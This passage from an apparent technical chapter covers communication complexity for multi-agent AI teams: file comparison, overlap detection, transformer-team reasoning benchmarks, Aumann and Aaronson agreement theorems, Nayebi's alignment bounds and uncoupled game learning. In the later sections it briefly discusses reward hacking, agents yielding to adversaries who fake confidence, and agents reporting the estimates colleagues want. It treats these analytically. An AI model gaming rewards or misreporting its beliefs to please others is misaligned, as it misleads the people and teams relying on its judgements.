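2. Now give x to Alice and y to Bob. At each turn, Alice sends what she would send on (x, x) and Bob sends what he would send on (y, y). Those two conversations are the same, so this one is the same again.
3. Alice can't tell this run from (x, x), so she concludes that the files are identical, which is wrong.
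4. Each of the 2ⁿ pairs therefore needs its own conversation. A protocol that sends at most c bits has at most 2ᶜ conversations, so c is at least n.

This bound rises to n + 1 because different files require at least one more conversation. *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) states this extra step as a general lemma.

Agents can check whether two files are identical by sending far fewer bits if they use random choices and accept a small chance of error. If Alice and Bob each hold a one-megabyte file, which is n = 8 million bits, Alice can treat hers as one huge number and divide it by a prime picked at random from the first 8 billion primes. She sends Bob the prime and the remainder, which takes about 76 bits. Bob divides his own file by the same prime and compares the remainders. Identical files always give the same remainder. If the files differ, the difference between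 the two numbers is below 2ⁿ, so it has fewer than n prime factors, and the chance that Alice picked one of them is less than 1 in 1,000. The number of bits sent grows only as log n, and no protocol in which each agent flips its own coins can reduce it by more than a constant factor.

If the agents share random bits from the start, the number of bits they must exchange doesn't grow with the file's length. Each shared random string picks out about half the positions in the file, and Alice reports whether she has an odd or even number of 1s there. When the files differ, Bob's answer differs from hers half the time, so ten such reports miss a difference with probability 1/1,024. An operator could put the shared bits in the common prompt. A 1991 theorem by Ilan Newman shows that using shared rather than private random bits never reduces communication by more than about log n bits, where n is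 the file's length.

Git also compares short hashes instead of whole files. But its hash function is fixed, so an attacker who finds two different files with the same hash can defeat the comparison. The attacker can't prepare such a pair if Alice picks her prime after the files are chosen.

### Finding an overlap

In the disjointness problem, each of two agents has a list of items drawn from the same n possibilities, and they must learn whether any item is on both lists. The fooling set pairs each list S with its complement, the list of everything not in S. The two lists in each pair share no items, but if S and T differ, then S shares an item with the complement of T, or T shares one with the complement of S. There are 2ⁿ such pairs, so a deterministic protocol again needs n + 1 bits.

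Randomness hardly helps agents detect an overlap between their lists. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger, and separately Alexander Razborov, proved in 1992 that a randomized protocol still needs Ω(n) bits, even if it may be wrong a third of the time. The trick with odd and even counts works for comparing files because each agent can compute its half of the check alone. An overlap depends on the positions where both lists have an item, and neither agent can compute half of that check from its own list.

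For example, two coding agents are each about to edit some of the 10,000 files in a repository and need to determine whether they will edit any of the same files. The table shows how much they must communicate to do this.

| What the agents know or accept | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Any lists are possible, and no errors | 10,001 |
| Any lists are possible, with a very small chance of error | About 4,800 |
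| Each list has at most 20 files, and no errors | At most 281 |
| Someone draws the two lists independently from known probabilities, and the agents accept some errors | A constant times 100 |

The 4,800 comes from a limit for large n, about 0.4827 bits per item, which *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-Party, and multiparty settings* (2017) attributes to earlier work by Braverman and others. If the lists are short, Alice can name her files at 14 bits each. Johan Håstad and Avi Wigderson found a randomized protocol that uses even fewer bits for large enough problems. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), the number of bits it uses is proportional to the length of the lists and doesn't depend on the number of possible items.

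*Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) revisits the line of work behind the last row. When the lists are independent, the communication required falls from order n to order √n. The hard cases are lists that depend on each other. In Razborov's proof, each list contains a quarter of all items, and the two share either one item or none. Agents that try to stay out of each other's way produce similar lists, which are long and overlap very little.

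Finding out whether any two of seven agents share a file takes at least as much communication as it does with only two agents, since the other five lists may be empty. It takes less communication when the agents know in advance that either no two lists overlap or all of them share exactly one file, because at least one list must then be short. For this case, *Asymptotically Optimal Lower Bounds on the NIH-Multi-Party Information* (2009) proves a lower bound of Ω(n/k), where k is the number of agents and n is the number of possible files.

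Ordinary software can exchange this much data easily, since 10,001 bits is about 1.25 kilobytes. But lists that pass through a language model can take up a lot of its context. If a file path takes ten tokens (words or pieces of words), a list of 2,500 files fills 25,000 tokens of the recipient's context. The agents should therefore have a program compare the lists and report only the result.

### A summary is a message to a later self

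The same bounds apply to a single agent that reads more than fits in its context. Suppose an agent reads one list of files, its software replaces the context with a summary to free up space, and the agent then reads a second list. The summary is Alice's message, and the agent that reads the second list is Bob. To be sure of detecting any overlap between lists drawn from 10,000 files, the summary needs at least 10,000 bits. That is about 600 tokens if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the model uses them with perfect efficiency, but readable summaries are much less efficient.

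Computer scientists use this argument to show how much memory a program needs when it can read its data only once. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* shows that the memory bound falls from order n to order n/p if the program can read the data p times.

Another weakness of summaries is that they travel in only one direction. Suppose the agent will later need to know whether one particular file changed, but can't tell yet which file. The summary must then contain order n bits, even if the agent accepts some errors. If the agent can go back and ask, it needs only 14 bits to identify the file and one bit for the answer. An agent that keeps its full notes in the repository and looks things up therefore needs far less context than one that tries to carry everything forward.

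Communication bounds also apply to players who each know only their own payoffs and want to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, as Roughgarden explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2017). Researchers have also asked how much agents must communicate to bring their beliefs into agreement.

### A model of transformer teams

Yao's model counts only the communication between agents and ignores the time they spend on their own computation. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) count both in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. Their agents are copies of one transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models.

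An input of N symbols is split into w equal parts, one for each agent. At each step, an agent either adds one token to its own chain of reasoning or sends one token to another agent or to everyone. It can receive only one token at a time, and a longer message counts as several. One agent, the manager, gives the answer. The agents are transformers with hard attention, a simplification in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position, instead of taking a weighted mixture of many positions as real heads do. The number of heads and layers stays fixed regardless of input length.

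Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measure three things:

- Size is the total number of steps that all the agents take together, or the total work.
- Depth is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it, which roughly corresponds to elapsed time.
- Communication is the number of steps at which an agent sends something.

A team can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, because one agent can simulate the whole team. For each step, it writes an agent's name and then the token that agent would have produced. When it writes for agent 3, it attends only to agent 3's part of the input and the messages agent 3 has received. Its record is about twice as long as all the team's steps combined, so w agents need at least roughly 1/w of the time a single agent needs.

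If a team's communication stays constant as the input grows, the team can be faster than a single agent by at most a constant factor. Suppose a constant number of messages is enough for any number of agents, including one agent per symbol. With one agent per symbol, each agent has at most a few messages to process besides its symbol, so it needs only a constant number of steps. A single transformer can do the same work in a constant number of steps because it processes all the positions of its input in parallel. With a few extra layers, it can carry out all the agents' short computations as it reads, and then write a constant number of steps to work through the messages.

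### Recall, state tracking and chains of facts

These two results leave three possibilities, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a natural task for each. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Task | Total work | Time | Tokens sent | Benefit of more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | w | Constant | Constant | Longer inputs |
| State tracking | N | N/w + log w | w | Longer inputs and less time |
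| k-hop reasoning | wk | k | k | Longer inputs |

In recall, the input is a list of keys with values, and the agents must find the value for one key. For example, seven agents might each have part of a log and look for the entry with a certain error code. Attention can find a matching key in one step, so every agent checks its part at once, and the one that finds the entry sends the value to the manager. The number of messages stays constant only if the other agents send nothing. In the paper's detailed proof, however, each of them reports that it found nothing, which would make the number grow with w.

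State tracking means working out the combined effect of a long sequence of operations, such as 1,000 successive changes to a configuration file. The simplest case is parity, which asks whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. When N operations are divided among w agents, each agent combines its own share in N/w steps, and the agents then repeatedly merge their results in pairs, which takes about log w rounds. With 1,000 bits and seven agents, that is about 143 steps and three rounds of merging, compared with 1,000 steps for one agent.

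This is close to the best possible. Amiri and colleagues proved in 2025 that a hard-attention transformer needs a chain of reasoning proportional to N to compute the parity of N bits. A team of w agents can't reduce the total work, so it needs time at least proportional to N/w. Every agent must also send something, because changing one bit in its part of the input changes the answer.

In k-hop reasoning, the agents follow a chain of k facts, as in "Who is the supervisor of the boss of John?" A coding team does this when it traces a function call through modules that different agents have read. A manager agent broadcasts the first question, the agent with that fact replies, and the manager uses the reply to ask the next question. This takes order k steps and messages. In the worst case, consecutive facts always belong to different agents, so each lookup must wait for the previous answer. The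 lower-bound proof gives two agents alternate steps in a sequence of k rearrangements of five objects. Computing the final order is known to require Ω(k) bits of communication. The corresponding bound on time is weaker by a logarithmic factor, since one token can carry several bits.

### Tests on Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried these protocols on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They routed the messages with ordinary code and used prompts to assign each agent its role. For comparison, they gave each of eight agents the whole input and took a majority vote of their answers.

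Splitting the input generally helped as problems got longer. When the 8B model looked for one sentence in a long text, voting got worse with length, while the team that split the text did not. On parity, merging results in a tree beat the other methods at all lengths, up to 512 bits. On chains of 4 to 20 facts, asking one question at a time usually beat voting, except sometimes on the shortest chains. The time taken, estimated from token counts, mostly followed the theory. It rose slightly in the parity teams that communicated most, because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure.

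These tests show that real models can carry out the protocols, but they can't confirm the lower bounds, which apply to every possible protocol. Both models are also old, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because those don't always follow a prescribed method.

The theory also assumes that agents never make mistakes. In the parity tree, each wrong intermediate result flips the final answer, so the answer is wrong whenever an odd number of calls go wrong. If each of M calls fails independently with probability ε, this happens with probability

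(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴹ)/2.

Processing a 256-bit string in groups of four takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls. If 1 per cent of calls fail, the team gets the wrong answer about 41 per cent of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. To reduce this to about 8 per cent, the failure rate must fall to one call in a thousand.

### Which bounds vanish when one agent can read everything

All these bounds on communication assume that the information is divided between agents. If one agent can read both files, both lists or the whole chain of facts, it can answer without receiving any messages. The bound on the work needed for parity comes instead from the transformer architecture, so an agent that can run code can avoid it by counting the 1s with one short command.

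| Bound | If one agent can hold all the input | If agents can run any program |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to compare files or find an overlap | Vanishes | Remains |
| Size of a summary between two readings | Vanishes | Remains |
| Messages for state tracking or k-hop reasoning | Vanishes | Remains |
| Steps of reasoning for parity | Remains | Vanishes |

The recall result also depends on the architecture. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that recall would be harder for a recurrent network, which reads its input in order and has limited memory, than for a transformer, though the recurrent network might track state more efficiently. Their lower bounds also hold, under mild conditions, for transformers with ordinary attention and limited numerical precision.

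The seven coding agents can all read the repository, so its contents are divided only if they don't fit in one context. Test results, failed attempts and answers from the user remain private until an agent passes them on. Committing them to the repository for other agents to read is also communication, so the bounds still apply. But each agent then writes its findings once, and the others can look up just the parts they need.

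A model with room for all the information also may not use it well. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with a single agent that received the team's whole input, which grew with the size of the team. The tasks ranged from finding the largest number, where one agent can collect everyone's result, to sorting, where any agent may need data from any other. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's success rates as percentages.

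| Number of parts | Collecting tasks: one agent | Collecting tasks: team | Sorting and similar: one agent | Sorting and similar: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The single agent got much worse as the input grew, but it still outperformed the team. The gap may be even larger for small teams, because pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time in the same paper's overall results.

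### Why teams fail to pool what they know

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average success rate in the full set of *Silo-Bench* experiments, at 36.9 per cent. A shortage of messages doesn't explain the failures. Finding the largest of 100 agents' numbers and telling everyone takes 198 messages, while DeepSeek-V3.1's teams of 100 sent about 1,400 on average across all tasks.

Liu and colleagues' breakdown of runs only partly supports their conclusion that agents exchange enough information but fail to combine it. In 28.6 per cent of the runs they classified, an agent had received all the data and still computed the wrong answer. But in 37.2 per cent, an agent submitted its answer too early, in one case after hearing from only 28 of the 100 agents. In 29.9 per cent, the agents ended with different answers. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

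The choice of channel had a limited effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best when every message went to everyone (40.4 per cent) and worst with shared files (31.5 per cent). GPT-OSS-120B did best with direct messages. On the hardest tasks, teams where one agent took charge of collecting the data did worse, because that agent had too much to process. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues warn of the same bottleneck and suggest combining results in stages, as in the parity tree.

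People also have trouble pooling information. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and people can identify the right one only by combining what each knows privately. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found that groups spend much more time discussing shared facts than private ones, and choose correctly less often than groups in which everybody has all the facts. HiddenBench turns the idea into 65 tasks for language models. According to *PerspectiveGap* (2026), teams did far worse on it than a single agent with complete information. Sampling more answers from one agent cannot replace discussion here because, as *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) notes, repeated queries to one agent cannot reveal a clue that only another agent has.

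Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, separated the difficulty of pooling facts from the difficulty of finding them. They built problems from 12 collections of legal, financial, medical and software material, and for each problem identified a minimal set of facts that together support the right decision. They tested eight models in three settings. In the first, one model received all the facts; in the second, each member of a team received one fact; in the third, each member received a document containing its fact. In both team settings, a coordinator questioned the members one at a time and then decided. In one tax problem, for instance, a member might be told that George was paid $5,012, or might have to find this in a longer text.

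Dividing the facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, and hiding them in documents lowered it by another 19.9. The comparison used only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, which may slightly favour the single model. The 22.9-point drop also combines several effects, because needing to send messages is not the only way a team differs from a single model.

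Length limits on messages did matter in one test. On legal problems, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time with 32 tokens per message and 78.6 per cent with 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain, so by then something else was holding the teams back. Follow-up tests by Park and colleagues found two likely causes:

- *The coordinator asked questions that were too narrow.* On financial problems, letting each member speak in turn worked better than having a coordinator question them. The advantage was 17.8 points when each member had one fact and 31.4 when one member had nearly all of them. That member answered the question it received and left out the rest. The difference between the two cases disappeared when the coordinator's question was replaced with a simple invitation to contribute.
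- *Members with nothing useful to say spoke anyway.* On tax problems where some members had documents but no relevant fact, teams succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted those members' messages and had the model decide again, the rate rose to 68.9 per cent.

Park and colleagues trained teams of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on contract problems, rewarding them only for the quality of their final decisions. The coordinator learned to question every member, which it had previously done in 80.6 per cent of cases, and the team's score rose from 12 to 22 per cent. On merger agreements, which the team hadn't trained on, the coordinator again questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent.

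## Agents that start from different beliefs

Two agents can share all their evidence and still disagree if they began with different beliefs about what it means. For example, two of the seven coding agents might read the same failed test, and one might think such failures are usually harmless while the other thinks they are usually serious. Sending each other the test log again won't settle the disagreement. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before making any observations of its own. Whether two agents can reach the same opinion by talking depends largely on whether they have the same prior.

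### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that agents with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". If they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. This holds even if the agents have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

For example, a release may have a database fault, a network fault, both or neither. Each fault is present with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The release fails with probability 2/3 if it has only the database fault, 1/3 if it has only the network fault, 1 if it has both and 0 if it has neither. Agent A has checked the database and found the fault. Agent B has checked the network and found no fault.

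1. A doesn't know about the network, so its estimate is 5/6, the average of 2/3 and 1. B doesn't know about the database, so its estimate is 1/3.
2. A announces 5/6. If the database had been sound, A would have said 1/6, so B now knows about the fault and moves to 2/3.
3. B announces 2/3. If the network had been faulty, B would have said 1, so A also moves to 2/3.

The agents have not split the difference, which would have given 7/12. Each has worked out what the other must have seen.

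To prove the theorem, suppose it is common knowledge that A's estimate is p and B's is q. Let C be the set of situations consistent with what is common knowledge. A's possible observations divide C into groups, and A's estimate is p in every group, so the average of A's estimates over C is p. B's possible observations divide C differently, but B's estimate is q in every group, so the average of B's estimates over C is q. Both averages are over the same set with the same prior, so p equals q. With different priors, the two averages could differ, and the disagreement could last forever.

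### How many messages it takes

Aumann's theorem applies to agents whose estimates are already common knowledge, and doesn't limit how long they must talk to get there. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that if two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, then after at most 1/(δε²) messages their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible states of the world. For ε = δ = 0.1, it is 1,000 messages.

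The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all the situations the prior allows. When B hears A's estimate, B's new estimate draws on everything that went into A's estimate as well as on B's own evidence. The average square of B's estimate then exceeds that of A's by exactly the average squared difference between the two estimates. If the estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, their average squared difference is more than δε². Every message therefore raises the average square by more than δε² until the agents agree. The average square can't exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

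Instead of sending exact numbers, the agents can announce whether their numbers are "high", "medium" or "low" relative to what an outsider would expect from the conversation so far. Each announcement takes two bits, and the number of messages stays of the same order.

This is compatible with the bounds on divided information, under which two agents may need thousands of bits to find out whether their lists of files overlap, because here the agents only have to agree on the *probability* of an overlap. As Aaronson says, his measure doesn't depend on whether their estimates match reality. The probability 1 − δ also comes from the agents' own prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, they may disagree much more often than they expect.

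Aaronson constructed a case where agents who announce their estimates need almost 1/ε² messages to agree, while a different protocol needs only two short messages. The best lower bound he proved for all protocols is of order log(1/ε) bits. When there are N agents and each may hear only from its neighbours, order Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to agree, where d is the diameter of the network.

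### Dropping the common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this work to N agents, some of them human, with different priors. They must agree on M tasks, such as judging how helpful, honest or harmless a model's behaviour is. Each task j has up to D possible states and a function fⱼ that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents meet the criterion if, for every task j and every pair of agents i and k,

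Pr(|Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ) > 1 − δⱼ,

where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is agent i's estimate of fⱼ given what it knows at the end. The agents know how each other's observations divide up the states, and they report their estimates honestly.

Nayebi's upper bound, with ε the smallest of the tolerances and δ the overall chance of failure, is

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

The first term is the communication needed to find a common prior. The agents announce their estimates in turn, and Nayebi argues that while they disagree, some agent will hear a surprising message within order N messages and can rule out a state. Each agent starts with D possible states and can rule out states fewer than D times, so N agents need order N²D messages per task. Their beliefs are then compatible with some common prior, according to a result that Nayebi extends from the game theorist Ziv Hellman.

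The agents adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's method, which produces the second term. The term's high powers come partly from assuming that the agents are arranged in a ring, and partly from dividing the allowed chance of failure among all pairs and tasks. Nayebi also uses δ² in Aaronson's bound, where Aaronson has δ. Using δ would reduce the second term to M²N⁵/(ε²δ).

If 40 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about 1.1 trillion, and the first term comes to about 54 trillion messages for seven agents and one task. The factor D comes from sending one estimate at a time. An agent can instead report everything it has observed about the state in 40 bits. After all seven agents have done this, using 280 bits in total, no further message can rule anything out.

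The first stage also seems to need an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. Suppose two agents have no private evidence, and one has a prior of 0.9 and the other a prior of 0.2. Each already knows what the other will announce, so neither is surprised and neither changes its belief. If they shared a prior, a disagreement would guarantee a surprising announcement, but here it doesn't. These two can agree only if they observe the outcome or if one of them changes its prior for some reason other than evidence.

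### Does the cost grow with the square of the team?

Nayebi's general lower bound is Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits. The proof starts from Aaronson's argument for two agents. Alice and Bob each hold a random whole number from 1 to 2ⁿ and estimate the sum of the two, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If Alice sends t bits, Bob can distinguish at most 2ᵗ messages, so a wide range of values for her number remains possible. The chance that their estimates are within ε is then at most 4ε·2ᵗ. To agree with probability 1 − δ, Alice and Bob must each send at least log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is at least five bits each.

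The extended version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), applies this to N agents with a sum function and a common prior, adding up the communication needed for every pair. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi still described the N² as the number of pairs of agents.

Adding up the bits for every pair of agents counts the same bits many times, because several agents can use the same message. Suppose seven agents each hold a number and want to agree on the scaled sum to within 0.01. Six of them round their numbers to ten bits and send them to the seventh, which adds them to its own and sends the result back to each. This takes 12 messages and 120 bits, and each extra agent adds only two messages. If the agents can broadcast, as they do in Nayebi's model, each posts its number once.

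When agents share a prior, they can avoid the N² factor for any function by communicating through one central agent. The network then has diameter 2, so by Aaronson's bound, order N/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to agree, and he notes that the messages can be short. With ε and δ fixed, this grows in proportion to N. The N² therefore comes from a protocol in which agents reach agreement pair by pair. However, a faulty central agent can mislead all the others.

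The growth with M, the number of tasks, is more believable because separate questions need separate answers, but it is linear. For seven agents, 1,000 tasks and ε = 0.01, Nayebi's formula gives about 41 kilobytes if its hidden constant is 1. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and notes that the number of bits becomes exponential if there are exponentially many tasks, for example one objective for every state. That conclusion depends on whether human values are that numerous and unrelated, since M is small if a few principles settle most cases.

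Two further lower bounds cover narrower classes of protocol. Both use ν, which measures how far apart the agents' priors are. For two agents, ν is the sum, over all states, of the difference between the probabilities they assign.

| Lower bound in bits | Protocols it covers |
|---|---|
| MN² log(1/ε) | All, as Nayebi states it |
| MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) | Those that leave the agents' beliefs sufficiently close together |
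| MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) | Those that first build a common prior in a prescribed way, with each bit shifting the odds by at most a fixed factor |

Only the last row contains D. Under its condition on messages, no message may rule out a state completely, which excludes a plain, reliable report such as "the database has the fault". Nayebi defends the condition as realistic because agents usually revise their beliefs gradually. That may well be true of persuasion, but coding agents mostly exchange test results, which can rule out a state completely.

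### Limited computation and noisy messages

The results so far assume unlimited computation. Aaronson also considered agents that can only evaluate the quantity in a given state and draw random samples of states from their own or each other's beliefs. To interpret a message, such an agent must estimate what the other agent would have sent in each possible state. Later messages depend on earlier ones, so it must draw samples within samples, with one level for each message. With the settings in Nayebi's theorem and ε = 0.1, each level multiplies the number of samples by at least 400, so three levels take at least 64 million.

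Nayebi's time bound for such agents is therefore exponential in D, N and M. Even two agents with a common prior, one task and ε = δ = 1/2 might need about 10 to the power of 19 trillion calls to these basic operations, whereas perfect reasoners would finish within eight messages.

That figure is an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't show that limited agents must be slow. Much of the computation goes toward meeting an extra requirement, that even an observer with unlimited computing power could barely tell the agents' conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. Aaronson's own procedure was also exponential in the accuracy, and he expected that others could improve it considerably.

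In these theorems, the agents deliberately add noise to their messages. If an agent says "high" above some threshold and "low" below it, an estimate that falls almost exactly on the threshold would take a huge number of samples to classify. A little random noise blurs the threshold and makes the message easier to imitate. For two perfect reasoners with a common prior, the noise only doubles Aaronson's bound, to 2/(δε²) messages. But the proof requires noise with a suitable distribution, and the theorem doesn't cover accidental misunderstandings.

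Nayebi proves that if two priors differ only about a very rare state, agents that rely on samples must draw enough of them to find it, and that number can be exponential in D. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable in large state spaces, and recommends concentrating oversight on the most dangerous cases. The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem shows only that sampling misses rare states, not that a system will exploit them. An agent that can read the code may also find a rare failure without sampling.

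### Agreeing without being right

Agents can meet the agreement criterion without learning anything. Aaronson points out that they agree at once if they all ignore their evidence and answer 1/2. Honest, rational agents can also stop exchanging estimates too early. Suppose a release works only if the client and the server use the same format, and one agent knows the client's format while the other knows the server's. If each format is A or B with equal probability, independently of the other, both agents put the chance of success at 1/2 whatever they have seen. These equal estimates are common knowledge, so announcing them reveals nothing, although telling each other the formats would settle the question. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) distinguishes mere agreement from agreement on the belief the agents would hold if they pooled all their information. One question that Aaronson's work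 left open, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), is when an agreed estimate is approximately correct.

Agents can choose the same action without having equal estimates, but nearly equal estimates don't guarantee the same choice. If the team has a rule to release when the risk of failure is below 20 per cent, agents whose estimates range from 1 to 15 per cent all choose to release, while two agents at 19 and 21 per cent choose differently. Nayebi acknowledges that agreement on full estimates isn't always necessary, and that the framework can apply to the choice of action instead. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* shows that agents that tell each other only which action they prefer reach agreement within order 1/(εδ) rounds, however many quantities their beliefs cover.

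The framework is less suited to disagreements about values, because every agent in it has the same function fⱼ and is uncertain only about the state. A person and a model with different goals can agree on every probability and still be in conflict, unless fⱼ measures what the person wants and the model has that as a goal. Nayebi's criterion therefore tests whether agents share judgements, which is only part of what people usually mean by alignment.

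### Do language models fit the assumptions?

Copies of one language model come unusually close to having a common prior. Aaronson discusses an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that if two people's priors differ, we can go back to a time before the influence that made them differ. This is literally possible for the seven coding agents, because they are the same model in the same state until they receive their separate instructions. Those instructions may then give them different priors. For example, telling one agent to be a sceptical reviewer gives it no evidence about the code but changes how it weighs evidence, which amounts to changing its prior.

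Models from different developers have learned from much of the same text, and GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini make strongly correlated forecasting errors, which suggests that their starting beliefs are similar. But Aumann's theorem requires identical priors, so it doesn't guarantee agreement between agents whose priors are only close. A common prior can also be wrong, so if all seven agents learned the same outdated fact about a software library, they will immediately agree on it.

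The assumption that language models update as Bayesians do is harder to defend. Hanson proved a consequence of Bayesian updating that makes a good test. Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior, and Alice now puts the chance of some event at 90 per cent while Bob puts it at 5 per cent. Once Alice has told Bob her estimate, she should expect his new one to be 90 per cent on average. It may turn out higher or lower, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to move only part of the way. A model that always moves a fixed fraction of the way towards another agent's estimate fails this test.

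The theorems also depend on what agents can infer from each other's estimates. B learned about the database fault only because B knew what A would have said otherwise. If an agent reports the estimate it thinks its colleagues want, they will draw conclusions about its evidence from a number that doesn't reflect that evidence. Sampling causes a milder version of the problem, since a model may give a different estimate each time it is asked the same question.

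### Agreement by yielding

Agents can converge simply because some of them give way. In the mathematics test by Lee and colleagues, honest agents gave up most of their correct answers when the method gave more weight to confident agents and adversaries claimed full confidence. This weighting was partly responsible, so the test doesn't show how readily the models would have yielded without it, but it does show that a team can converge on claims without good evidence.

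Agents can do similar damage by withholding their doubts, a problem stated in the title of *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026). The Bayesian explanation is that other agents may take this silence as evidence that an agent has no doubts.

Aaronson's proof suggests a way to tell whether agents are exchanging information or just yielding to each other. When Bayesian agents with a common prior learn from each other, no agent's average squared estimate can fall. In the example of the two faults, A's average square over all four possible cases rises from 0.36 to 0.39 if the agents reason correctly, but falls to 0.28 if they meet halfway. An operator could record each agent's estimates before and after discussion on many questions and check whether the average square falls. This test depends on the agents' initial probabilities being roughly accurate, and it can fail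 to detect an agent that copies a better-informed one. When the outcomes are known, it is simpler to check whether discussion made the estimates more accurate.

The operator can also make the agents less likely to yield by having all seven submit their estimates, and the evidence for them, before they read anyone else's. The evidence matters more than the estimates, as the case of the two formats shows. If the agents have pooled their evidence and still disagree about whether the release is safe enough, they probably differ in their priors or in how much risk they accept. Further discussion is unlikely to help, and the user can decide how much risk is acceptable.

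## Agents that learn separately from their own rewards

The seven coding agents serve one user, who can settle their disagreements. Agents with different owners may agree on every fact and still have different goals, and often nobody has the authority to choose between them. If each agent also learns from its own reward, without knowing what the others are rewarded for, further limits apply even if every message arrives on time and no agent lies or fails.

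### Games and equilibria

A game has a set of agents, a list of actions for each agent, and a payoff function for each agent, which gives its reward for every combination of actions. An agent can pick one action outright or draw one at random, with probabilities it chooses. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating alone. The equilibrium is pure if every agent picks an action outright and mixed if some draw at random. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium, though it may be mixed. Learning can stop at an equilibrium because no agent has a reason to change, but the outcome may still be bad for all of them.

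For example, agents A, B and C belong to different firms, and each must run its jobs on server 1 or server 2. A earns 1 if it is on a different server from B, B earns 1 if it is on a different server from C, and C earns 1 if it is on a different server from A. An agent otherwise earns nothing. Two of the three always share a server, so at least one agent always wants to move, and the game has no pure equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, each agent chooses its server by tossing a fair coin. The economist James Jordan introduced this game in 1993.

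A learning rule determines how an agent changes its strategy as play goes on. The rule is uncoupled if it may use the agent's own payoffs and everyone's past play, but not the other agents' payoffs. This describes most separate learners, since other agents' actions are much easier to observe than their payoffs.

### Why uncoupled learners can miss the equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied uncoupled rules under which each agent's probabilities change smoothly in continuous time, at a rate that depends only on its own payoffs and everyone's current probabilities. The rules are deterministic and have no memory. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no such rule converges in every game to a Nash equilibrium that is stable, meaning that the agents return to it after any small displacement. This holds even if each game has only one equilibrium.

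The server game proves this. Suppose C earns 1.5 instead of 1 when it is on server 1 and A is on server 2. If A picks server 1 with probability x, C earns an average of 1.5(1 − x) on server 1 and x on server 2. C is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which requires x = 0.6. In the only equilibrium of the new game, A therefore picks server 1 with probability 0.6, while B and C still pick each server with probability 0.5.

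1. A rule that always reaches the equilibrium must stay there. In the new game, A must therefore stay at 0.6 when B and C are at 0.5.
2. A's own payoffs are the same in both games, and its rule can't use C's. In the original game, A therefore also stays at 0.6 when B and C are at 0.5, although it ought to return to 0.5.
3. Other values in place of 1.5 give the same result for any small displacement of A, and similar changes to the other payoffs give it for B and C. No agent reacts to its own displacement.

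Let fᵢ be the rate at which agent i's probability xᵢ changes. Near the equilibrium, a 3 × 3 matrix describes how each rate responds to each agent's displacement. The equilibrium is stable in the required sense only if all three eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts, which would make their sum negative. But the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the agents' responses to their own displacements:

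λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = ∂f₁/∂x₁ + ∂f₂/∂x₂ + ∂f₃/∂x₃ = 0.

The equilibrium therefore can't be stable. To a first approximation, a small region of starting points around it keeps its volume, so the region can't shrink to a point.

As in the proofs about distributed systems, an agent that sees the same thing in two situations does the same thing in both. Earlier results of this kind, starting with one by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, assumed that agents roughly act in their own interest. Hart and Mas-Colell assumed nothing about how agents reason, so their result holds however intelligently the agents use the same information.

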